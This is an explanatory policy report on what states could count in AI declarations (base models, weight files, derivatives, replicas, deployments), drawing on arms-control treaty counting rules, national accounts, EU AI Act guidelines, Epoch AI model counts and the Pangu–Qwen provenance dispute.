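# What states could count in AI declarations: base models, weight files, derivatives, deployments and running instances

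## Declarations, units of account and the parts of an AI system

A declaration is a statement that one government gives to others about what it holds or does, whether or not a treaty requires it. Governments have long exchanged declarations about missiles, tanks and troop movements, and they could do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). A declaration's unit of account is what it counts as one item, such as a tank or a missile launcher. AI has no obvious unit of account. A single trained model can exist as many identical files, run on many machines at once and give rise to thousands of altered versions, and people call any of these "an AI".

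### Informing and promising

Declarations are one kind of confidence-building measure, a step that lowers mistrust between states without necessarily limiting anything. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, traces the need for such measures to misperception. It cites wars caused partly by one side misreading the other, and false alarms that came close to a nuclear exchange. Its historical examples of such measures include direct telephone lines between capitals, reports on weapon transfers, foreign observers at military exercises and the exchange of data on troop movements under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe. A military that already knows how many brigades its neighbour keeps near the border is more likely to be able to tell a routine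 rotation from a build-up.

A declaration of this sort only informs, while a numerical commitment is a promise stated in a number of units: a ceiling, a freeze, a reduction, a ratio between two countries, or a duty to report each new item. This difference matters a good deal for the choice of unit. Suppose a government tells a rival that its companies operate "about ten very large models". The rival learns something, even if nobody has settled what "very large" means or whether two versions of one model count as one or two. It can ask for clarification, and the next declaration can be clearer. The government could also give rounded figures in several units.

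Suppose the same government has promised to hold no more than ten. Whether it keeps the promise depends on the points that the looser statement left open, and each government has a reason to settle them in its own favour. The promise therefore needs counting rules like those in arms treaties, which are agreed rules for what counts as one item and when it enters or leaves the count. A ceiling also means that a state close to the limit can gain by presenting two models as one. A duty to report each new item is easy to meet if new items appear a few times a year, but unworkable if they appear a thousand times a day.

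States rarely start by promising to limit themselves. Shoker and colleagues observe that governments are often reluctant to join agreements that demand much transparency about their capabilities, and even less willing to accept limits without guarantees that their adversaries will do the same. They also note that confidence-building measures can start small and grow into formal rules. If both observations hold for AI, the first step is likelier to be a declaration that only informs, and officials who later draft a ceiling will probably use the same unit. That unit could work well enough for a first exchange of information but be poorly suited to setting a limit.

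### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese delegations first met officially on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described the Lima statement as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The Geneva channel had ended with the change of administration in Washington, and talks resumed only after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable given the pace of the technology. China's commerce ministry said the dialogue's first session took place in September, within a round of trade consultations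 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the arrangement now in force. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the wording that each government published. Both versions include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026". The American text calls the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The quoted passages do not oblige either side to tell the other which models it has, or how many. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

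It is unclear whether a separate November round took place. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes prepared remarks from 10 November in which Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. A week later, the governments had not announced a date for the round or said publicly who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

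Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The article mentions no separate round of AI talks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports in full Bessent's statement the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. By 28 November, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column on what the U.S.-China AI dialogue should take up next, still listed the exchange as due that month. As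 of early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of it.

The public record therefore contains an understanding about human control and a channel for emergencies, but no American or Chinese commitment to declare models. Other pairs of states may have made such a commitment to each other, publicly or privately.

Some of the questions around the talks come close to the problem of units. Before the September session, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the delegations to seek agreement on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the approach to open-source models among the unsettled matters. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*,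 by the Chinese state broadcaster's commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), named a shared grading of AI risks, the scope and deadlines of incident reports, and the inclusion of more countries as possible topics for November, but not an inventory of models.

The incident channel also has a counting problem. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an event warrants notice, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The first AI item that Washington and Beijing have to define together is therefore probably an incident, and they would need to define a model only when someone asks which one caused it.

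### What the proposals list

Most proposals for AI confidence-building measures do not involve counting models. Shoker and colleagues record a workshop that proposed six kinds of measure, none of them a count of models: crisis hotlines; the sharing of incidents; model, transparency and system cards; marks that show where a piece of content came from; joint red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and table-top exercises; and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. The closest is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a model, its tests and its risks. A government could count these cards, but it would first have to decide when a changed model needs a new one, which again raises the question of what unit to count. Other researchers have proposed that states declare large training runs, which does involve a number.

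Two remarks in the proceedings show why AI models would be awkward to count. First, the participants use "foundation model" for brevity to cover both base models, which come from the first large training process, and the fine-tuned models that developers adapt from them. Their example is ChatGPT, whose models OpenAI fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This shorthand does no harm in a discussion of hotlines, but an inventory that used it would list base models alongside their fine-tuned versions, and the total would rise whenever a company adapted a model it already had. Second, the participants point out that most developers of these models are not governments. A defence ministry can count its own tanks, but to declare AI models it would have to ask companies, and the companies would need to know what to report.

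Shoker and colleagues caution that it is often not obvious what a model can do after training, and that further testing tends to reveal new capabilities. This matters for any total, because two entries in a declaration may look alike but differ greatly in what they would let a state do.

### From training run to session

A model begins as a very long list of numbers with random values. In pre-training, the first and largest training process, a cluster of chips feeds the model text and has it predict each next fragment, or token. After every batch of predictions a program adjusts the numbers slightly, so that the same mistakes become less likely. Over trillions of tokens the numbers settle into the model's weights, the learned values that make it behave as it does. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a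 multiplication. For a model that uses all of its parameters (the individual weights) on every token, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A pre-training run is an event, with a date and an electricity bill. What it leaves behind is a base model, the first candidate for a unit.

A base model mostly continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into an assistant or a programming tool, developers fine-tune it by training it further on selected examples or rewarding the answers they want, usually at a small fraction of the original training cost. This produces a new model, called a derivative, and leaves the base model's weights on file unchanged. Developers can also make derivatives by merging the weights of two models, or by quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each weight at lower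 numerical precision. In distillation, they train one model on the outputs of another, which passes on abilities without copying any weights. The record of which model came from which is called the lineage. It is hardest to reconstruct after distillation, because comparing the two models' weights may show no relationship.

Weights at rest are data on a disk. The unit at this stage is the weight file, meaning one stored copy of the weights, even if it is split into several pieces. Its size is the number of parameters multiplied by the storage used for each. A trillion parameters take up two terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, one terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits. Unlike a tank, a weight file can be copied exactly and at little cost, and the original stays where it was.

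A stored file does nothing until an operator loads it into the memory of chips. A data-centre AI chip holds at most a few hundred gigabytes, so the operator has to spread a model with a trillion parameters over several chips. The loaded, working copy is called a replica. When more users arrive, the operator loads more replicas from the same file, and at quiet hours it can shut some down and use the chips for other work. The number of replicas may therefore change several times a day while the number of files stays the same.

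Each replica serves many sessions at once, where a session is one ongoing conversation or agent task. The chips process requests from different users together in batches. All the sessions share one set of weights, but each has its own text, which builds up as the session continues. Sessions can last from seconds to days. Members of the public and ministries usually see a deployment, which is a product, service or government use of a model. One deployment can use hundreds of replicas and more than one model, and the same model can be used in many deployments.

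### State A

State A is a hypothetical country with a single AI developer. The developer has done one pre-training run of 6×10²⁵ FLOP, which by the rule of thumb above is enough to train a one-trillion-parameter model on about ten trillion tokens. Everything else in the country's inventory derives from that run.

| Stage | Unit that appears | What State A has |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Base model | One model, M, with one trillion parameters |
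| Fine-tuning | Derivative | Three fine-tuned versions of M |
| Storage | Weight file | Each version at three precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits), all of them at each of 20 sites |
| Loading onto chips | Replica | 500 replicas, spread over the three versions |
| Use | Deployment and session | The services that the replicas supply, and however many sessions are open at the moment |
| Distillation and release | Open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download | One small model that the developer distilled from M and published, and 5,000 derivatives that outsiders have made of it |

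The table already gives the relevant facts, so the official who must declare how many AIs State A has needs to decide what to count, and better intelligence would not help. The official must decide, for example, whether the 4-bit file is the same model as the 16-bit file or a derivative of it, and whether a replica still counts when the operator shuts it down for the night. The 5,000 outside derivatives are the most difficult entry, because many of their makers may live abroad and State A may not know that most of these models exist. Reasonable officials could decide each question either way, and their totals would range from one to thousands. A rival government that received only the total could not tell which decisions produced it.

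## How arms treaties and national statistics choose what to count

State A's official faces a problem older than AI. A nuclear force also has several parts that could be counted: missiles, the silos and submarine tubes that launch them, the warheads they carry, bombers, and the bombs stored nearby. American negotiators and their Soviet, later Russian, counterparts changed what they counted from treaty to treaty as their means of checking improved and their worries shifted. Statisticians had to make a similar choice about software.

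### Launchers

In May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced a first agreement on offensive weapons, usually called SALT I. In this *Interim Agreement* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building additional fixed launchers, mostly silos, for land-based intercontinental missiles. The summary published with the text puts the American force at 1,054 missiles and the Soviet one at an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. Neither figure appears in the agreement's articles. A construction freeze doesn't require them, because each government only has to detect new construction by the other. The negotiators did set ceilings for submarines, of 710 launch tubes on 44 submarines for the United States and 950 on 62 for the Soviet Union. Both ceilings were above the existing forces, and a government could build up to its ceiling only by dismantling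 older launchers.

The agreement left the checking to "national technical means", meaning satellites and other sensors that a state operates without entering the other's territory. Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, a Congressional Research Service paper, explained the choice to count launchers rather than missiles or warheads partly by what these sensors could monitor. Satellites can detect silos, which take months to build and do not move, but they cannot detect spare missiles in a warehouse or the number of warheads under a nose cone.

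Both governments knew that the freeze left out missile improvements and mobile launchers. The agreement permitted modernisation, so within some limits on size a government could put a better missile with more warheads into an old silo without changing the count. The Americans had wanted to ban mobile launchers because they would be hard to verify, while the Soviet delegation argued that a freeze should not cover a weapon that neither side had. The United States dropped its proposal but announced that it would consider any deployment of mobile launchers inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

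### Missile types

By the late 1970s a single missile could carry several warheads and send each to a different target, so a launcher no longer represented a roughly fixed amount of destructive power. The SALT II negotiators still counted launchers but set a lower limit for launchers of multiple-warhead missiles, so they needed a rule for identifying those missiles.

The Soviet Union had tested some missile types both with one warhead and with several. According to Lowenthal, the Americans argued that nobody could tell how many warheads a missile carried once it was in its silo, so the count should assume the largest number seen in tests. SALT II (1979) classifies every missile of a type as multiple-warhead if that type has flown with two or more independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), even if it has also flown with one. Officials called this rule "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". A test flight,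 which the other side's radars could follow, therefore determined how every missile of that type was classified. A similar rule covered launchers.

When a category could not be seen from outside, SALT II could require a state to make it visible. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers, and it promised to give them observable differences showing that they could not perform a bomber's mission. The treaty never entered into force, but later negotiators kept its method of classifying by type.

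A rule that assumes each missile carries the maximum number of warheads is meant to prevent undercounting, but it could increase the number of real weapons. Lowenthal worked through an example for the talks that began in 1982. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven warheads but deployed it with three. Its 550 missiles therefore carried 1,650 warheads, but a strict rule would have counted 3,850. Lowenthal pointed out that if each missile counts as seven warheads, a government has a reason to install all seven.

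The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) limited warheads but did not count them directly. The US State Department's text of the treaty limits each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and to 6,000 warheads "attributed" to them. This is an attribution rule, which assigns a fixed number to a visible object instead of counting what it carries. For existing missile types, the two governments recorded the numbers in an agreed database. A new type would generally count as carrying the maximum number of warheads with which it had been tested in flight. The number for each test included the warheads the missile released and any release manoeuvres it performed without releasing one, so a government could not lower the count by practising releases without warheads.

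The treaty counted an American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight, up to a set number of aircraft. Other nuclear bombers counted as one warhead each. The treaty also set when an item entered the count. A missile entered when it first left the factory. A silo entered when builders had finished excavating and pouring the concrete, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first.

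These rigid rules produced some strange entries. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a State Department fact sheet, records that empty silos of the retired Peacekeeper missile continued to count as deployed launchers. So did 96 tubes on four submarines that the navy had converted to other uses, although the tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles. Missiles stored in the same bunker could also differ in legal status, with only some counted as deployed.

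### One bomber, one warhead

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, set three limits: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The third limit was meant to stop either government from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly fill. For missiles, the negotiators stopped assigning a set number of warheads to each type. They instead counted the re-entry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) actually mounted on each missile, and inspectors could check the number on site.

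That method would not have worked for bombers. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. The treaty instead assigns each bomber a fixed number, in the text reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI): "One nuclear warhead shall be counted for each deployed heavy bomber." According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, this struck a balance between the empty aircraft and the weapons stored on or near their bases. The low figure reflected a view that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike and therefore threaten stability less than missiles do. The analysis calls the treaty's "warhead" a unit of account. Pifer (2010), in *New START*, called the bomber rule "somewhat arbitrary".

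A hypothetical force shows how far the counts can diverge. Suppose a country has one submarine with 24 Trident D-5 missiles, each carrying four warheads, and 20 bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Suppose also that each bomber can carry 20 weapons, the top of the 6-to-20 range that the Federation of American Scientists (2010) gives for such aircraft. START I attributed eight warheads to each D-5 and ten to each American bomber of this kind.

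| Way of counting | 24 missiles | 20 bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads aboard on an ordinary day | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| START I count | 192 | 200 | 392 |
| New START count | 96 | 20 | 116 |
| Warheads aboard if the bombers are fully loaded | 96 | 400 | 496 |

All four totals are correct under their own rules. SALT I would have given a fifth total, 24, because it counted launch tubes and did not cover bombers.

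Pifer reports that the last START I data exchange, in July 2009, attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which actually deployed about 2,200. It attributed almost 3,900 to Russia, though most analysts put the real number at 2,600 to 2,700. The treaty's count therefore put the United States ahead by about half, although Russia was ahead by about a fifth according to the estimates of deployed warheads.

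The treaties are useful here as worked examples of counting, though the most elaborate of them, New START, is no longer in force. Russia suspended it in February 2023, and it expired on 5 February 2026, as DiNanno's *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control* (2026) and the Russian Foreign Ministry's statement on the treaty's expiration (2026) both confirm. Twelve days later a senior American official denied that the two countries were informally keeping to the limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders promised dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

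### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a government gives exact coordinates for 40 silos but omits five others, its declaration is correct but incomplete, and inspectors who visit all 40 sites will find no error.

The two properties call for different kinds of checking. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) describes how states without nuclear weapons declare the amounts and locations of their nuclear material, which international inspectors then measure. Finding a secret facility depends far more on tips from intelligence agencies and access to undeclared places. An earlier version of the inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building a weapon while under inspection, governments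 strengthened the rules so that inspectors could more easily investigate suspect sites.

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems that states have widely used. A successful concealment would not appear in the record, but these systems did detect the few known attempts at serious violations, which is better evidence than an absence of complaints.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, apply the same division to AI. Verifiers would first check that declared uses of computing are what the developer says they are, then look for undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres. The proposal accounts for computation on the scale of thousands of AI chips running for months. Completeness is easier to check at that scale, because a large cluster needs buildings, electricity and staff who might talk. The proposal would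 not establish how many copies of a finished model someone has stored.

### What checking gives away

States could solve most problems of completeness by letting rivals inspect everything, but they rarely agree to that. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off in monitoring. A state will disarm only if it can see enough of its rival's forces to confirm that the rival is disarming too. But the same access may reveal where those forces are, how they work or how weak they have become, and the observer could use this information in a war or in the next negotiation. If one side needs more access than the other can safely grant, they cannot reach an agreement, even if both would gain from spending less on weapons. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between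 the world wars, and in the Cold War.

START I had required each side to leave unencrypted most of the data its missiles sent back during test flights. In the New START talks, the Russians resisted doing so again. They were developing two new missiles while the Americans were keeping old ones, so, as Pifer recounts, they felt that the United States would learn a lot from the data while they would learn little. The two sides compromised by agreeing to share data from at most five tests a year.

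Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off by choosing a different unit. New START counted every warhead on a long-range missile as nuclear, even a conventional one. This made the count slightly less accurate, but Pifer notes that it removed the need for a much more intrusive inspection to tell nuclear from conventional warheads.

There is also some historical evidence that Coe and Vaynman's obstacle is not always decisive. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The risk of exposure may be greater for AI, because anyone who obtains a model's weights has the model, while an inspector does not acquire a missile by seeing it. Baker and colleagues therefore require any scheme they consider to protect models, data and code,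 but several of the technical methods they propose for this still need research.

### Originals and copies

Biological-weapons declarations largely list laboratories and programmes rather than organisms because organisms, unlike missiles, can multiply in storage. The closest precedent for AI, however, comes from economic statistics, because they cover software, which is as easy to copy as a weight file.

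The System of National Accounts is the international standard by which countries compile figures such as gross domestic product. Its 2008 edition divides the production of software, films and books into two stages. The first is making an original, which counts as an asset if its owner uses it in production for more than a year. The second is making copies of the original or selling licences to use it, and the accounts treat these copies and licences as separate products. A licence that a business buys and uses for several years also counts as an asset, while a household's purchase of a game counts as consumption.

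Statisticians add all this up in money. If the owner sells the original, they value it at its sale price. If the owner made it for internal use, they can estimate its value from the cost of producing it. For example, a company might spend 100 million dollars writing a program and sell 10,000 licences at 2,000 dollars each in the first year. Statisticians would record roughly 100 million dollars of investment in the original and 20 million dollars of licence sales, without having to decide whether the country now has one program or 10,001. If the company also gave away a million free copies, its recorded sales would not change.

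Valuing software in money works for national accounts because their purpose is economic. It allows statisticians to compare a payroll system with a video game, and it keeps cheap copies from dominating the total. The method also depends on the distinction between making something and reproducing it, which arms negotiators could adopt without using the prices. A rival government is not mainly worried about what a program cost, and it may be more concerned about a free copy in the wrong hands than an expensive original in a bank.

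Software exploits are closer to what such a government fears. An exploit is a piece of code or a technique that uses a flaw in software to break into a system, and intelligence services collect them. A state cannot prove the size of its collection by showing it, because an exploit loses most of its value once the software's maker learns of the flaw and fixes it. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold et al., 2023) proposes a way for states to compare their stockpiles without opening them. Each state enters descriptions of its vulnerabilities into a joint cryptographic calculation, which reveals only those that occur in more than one stockpile. The states can then consider reporting the shared flaws to the software's makers, since an exploit that a rival also holds is less valuable as a secret and could be used against a state's own systems.

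ExTRUST avoids part of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off because it lets a government learn of an overlap between its collection and its rival's without seeing the rest of the rival's collection. The comparison can miss a flaw that two states describe in different terms, so the participants still need an agreed rule for what counts as the same item. The cryptography also cannot show that a state entered everything it had.

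### Four tests for a unit

These cases suggest four properties that a unit of account should have, and each has an instructive failure behind it.

A unit is determinate if two honest counters get the same number. The SALT I negotiators agreed that modernisation would not "significantly" enlarge a silo, and defined this as no more than 10 to 15 per cent of its present dimensions. This was still imprecise, because a silo 15 per cent wider has about 32 per cent more volume, and one 15 per cent wider and deeper has about 52 per cent more. SALT II replaced the phrase with a limit of 32 per cent on the increase in internal volume, however the builders achieved it. By contrast, under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, each government used its own method to decide which of its warheads were deployed, so the two totals did not measure quite the same thing.

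The number should also be hard to change. To remove a silo from the count, Lowenthal writes, crews stripped out the cables, cut the power connections, blew up the structure and filled the hole with dirt. Bomber weapons were much easier to remove under the Moscow Treaty, because the United States counted only those on its bombers or in storage at bomber bases. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles to central depots over five years, which took them out of the count without destroying them.

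A unit is checkable if another state can confirm the number. A bottleneck in production can make a unit checkable even when its later movements are hidden. Mobile missiles are difficult to find once they have dispersed, so START I allowed American inspectors to watch them leave the factory at Votkinsk. New START dropped this permanent monitoring but required 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its plant, and every missile carried a unique identifier.

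Finally, a unit is relevant if it tracks what other states fear. At the end of 1979 the Soviet Union had 1,398 launchers for land-based missiles, about a third more than the American total of 1,054. By throw-weight, roughly the payload a missile can deliver, Lowenthal's figures put the Soviet land-based force at about four and a half times the American one. The launcher count did little to reassure American officials who worried about large Soviet missiles, and President Reagan's 1982 proposal would have equalised throw-weight in its second phase. Throw-weight was more relevant than the launcher count but harder to check, because analysts had to estimate it from intercepted test-flight data, some of which the Soviet Union had encrypted.

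Most treaty units do worse on one test in order to do better on another. START I's attributed warhead count was determinate and fairly easy to check, but it was wrong by thousands. New START's missile count was closer to the truth but required inspectors at the missile bases. How much each test matters depends on whether the number is used only for information or to set a limit. For example, a ceiling on the bombs at an airbase would mostly limit where a government stores them.

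## Counting base models

State A has fewer base models than any other item it could count. Each base model comes from one large pre-training run, so a count of base models is in effect a count of the runs that produced them. State A still has one base model after the developer sends M's weights to a twentieth site, compresses them to 4 bits or loads them onto more chips, because none of these steps repeats the run. National accounts similarly distinguish a software original from its copies.

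Engineers save the weights at intervals during training. Each saved version works as a model, but they all belong to the same run, so they add nothing to the total. Negotiators would still have to settle how large a run must be to count, when the resulting model is counted, and how much further work a developer can do on it before it becomes a different model.

### The European Commission's rule

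The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) officially answer the last two of these points. They explain the EU's AI Act, which places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

The Commission needed a rule because providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model against cyberattack, throughout its "lifecycle", so they have to know where that lifecycle begins and what belongs to it (paragraph 22). The Commission acknowledges that this is difficult, because a provider may develop a model through repeated, interlinked steps such as distillation, quantisation and merging (paragraph 23). It therefore reads "model" broadly. The lifecycle begins at the start of the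 large pre-training run, described in a footnote as the foundational run that uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it and fine-tuning may come after. Anything that the provider, or someone working on its behalf, later develops from that run belongs to the same model, whether before or after release. If another company modifies the model, a separate test applies, based on whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation.

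Paragraph 24 lists the practical consequences. A provider must keep the technical documentation for each model up to date throughout the model's lifecycle, apply its copyright policy over the same period and publish a summary of the training content. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing that risk, including before key decisions.

This broad reading suits a regulator because a provider cannot escape its duties by giving a new version a new name. Under a ceiling on base models, however, it would let a state develop new generations without adding to its count. Suppose State A's developer builds its next generation by training M on another ten trillion tokens. This would use another 6×10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the first run, but the work is downstream of that run, so on a literal reading of paragraph 23 State A would still have one model. Negotiators could prevent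 this by treating any later run above a set size as a new origin.

The Commission's starting point also means that a model exists, for legal purposes, before anyone can use it. Providers should estimate their total training computation before the run starts, and if the estimate passes the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. START I similarly counted a new silo from the pouring of its concrete. Declaring models this early could give other states months of notice, but the declarations would include some runs that fail.

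### One or two?

M and its three fine-tuned versions count as a single model under the Commission's rule, regardless of precision or number of sites. The small distilled model is harder to classify. The same developer made it from M, and paragraph 23 lists distillation among the steps that make a model's boundaries unclear, so the most natural reading of the rule is that the distilled model belongs to the same model and State A has one model in total.

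Counting training runs could give two base models. The developer may have started the small model from random numbers and then trained it on M's outputs, which is a separate training run. If the model has eight billion parameters and learned from ten trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives 4.8×10²³ FLOP. That is under 1 per cent of the computation used to train M, but it exceeds the 10²³ FLOP at which the Commission usually considers a language model to be general-purpose. People would readily call the result a base model if the developer had used the same computation to train it on ordinary text.

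An answer of one is easier for State A to defend, since its developer did a single pre-training run and both models trace back to it. State A could mention the small model in a note. A rival that counted every large run from fresh weights would get two, and neither government would have miscounted. The 5,000 versions made by outsiders do not affect either answer, because they all start from the small model's weights.

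### How many the world has

Published worldwide totals differ far more than the counts of one and two for State A. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (July 2025) credited China with 1,509 of the 3,755 large models released worldwide, or 40 per cent. The figures came from a Xinhua report citing that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China. The article does not define a large model, so readers cannot tell how big a model had to be to count, or whether a company's fine-tuned version of someone else's base model counted towards the national total.

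Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), which documents the American research group's database, sorts models into overlapping categories. A "large-scale" model took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. A "notable" model is, for example, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or the best of its time at something. A "frontier" model ranked among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. An earlier page, Epoch AI's *Large scale AI models*, counted only the top five as frontier models, so a model that ranked seventh at its release became a frontier model when the definition changed.

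| Category, mid-2025 | Rule for inclusion | Worldwide total |
|---|---|---|
| "Large models" (China Daily) | None given | 3,755 |
| Large-scale models (Epoch AI) | At least 10²³ FLOP | At least 324 |
| Large-scale models that are also notable (Epoch AI) | As above, plus a notability criterion | 156 |
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP (Epoch AI) | Publicly disclosed, with an estimate above the line | 33, and 22 more that Epoch could not rule out |
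| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Epoch AI) | As above | 2 |

China's figure is more than four times Epoch's worldwide total for large-scale models. If one government used China's method and another used Epoch's, each could report its count honestly and still accuse the other of fraud.

Even with a clear rule, an outside counter has to guess a lot, as the list of 33 shows. Epoch AI labels nine of its estimates as high-precision. Where a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch often inferred the training computation from a language model's test scores. When it tested this method on models with known values, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Claude 3 Opus, at an estimated 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP, is well within that margin of the threshold. The list also includes a model that was still in training, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. Epoch does not count different releases built on one model separately,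 but it lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 beside GPT-4o, noting that OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the three entries should be one. Most of these doubts come from commercial secrecy, and a government that can require answers from its own companies would have fewer of them.

### Projections

The number of base models matters to anyone who might have to process reports about them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It first estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year from the investment in the computing cluster, the hardware's performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the sizes of other runs relative to the largest will be distributed roughly as they were from 2010 to 2024,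 adjusted for the number of models expected to use more than a tenth of the largest run's computation. Finally, it samples the number of models expected to be released that year from this distribution and counts those above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch counts only new training runs. It counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This saves Epoch from tracking a potentially large number of variants, though Epoch concedes that some of them could be significant in their own right.

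In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. The cumulative total passes 10 models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 200 by 2030. The 2030 total ranges from 61 under more cautious assumptions to 528 under bolder ones. In the median scenario, nearly 80 new models would appear worldwide each year at the end of the decade, or one or two a week. An office that receives notifications could handle that number.

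Epoch's published list had two models above 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10²⁶ with a likely range that starts below the threshold. The projection was for ten models about half a year later, so the list is too early to confirm or refute it. Epoch also notes that leading developers now publish fewer training details. GovAI's separate forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, uses the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and projects between 103 and 306 models above it by the end of 2028. Epoch counted 33 in mid-2025.

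Both forecasts suggest that a fixed threshold will capture many more models each year. Epoch's forecast covers only models made public, so it would miss a military model that a government trained in secret, which may be the model other states most want to see in a declaration.

### Pangu and Qwen

Counting base models by origin requires states to agree on where each model came from, and developers have already disagreed about this. On 30 June 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, which it presented as its own base model. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

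Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the group's evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. Each layer of a language model contains four attention matrices, tables of weights that control how the model relates one token to another. They calculated the standard deviation of each matrix, which measures how widely its numbers spread, and tracked it from the first layer to the last, giving four curves per model. They then rescaled the curves and calculated how closely those of two models rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect match. Pangu and Qwen scored 0.927 on average across the four curves, and 0.973 on the closest. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

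Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, while Qwen2.5-14B uses all of its parts. Yoon and colleagues argued that Huawei had converted Qwen2.5-14B into Pangu, a process called upcycling. They pointed to an older Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled, and whose curves had stayed much the same.

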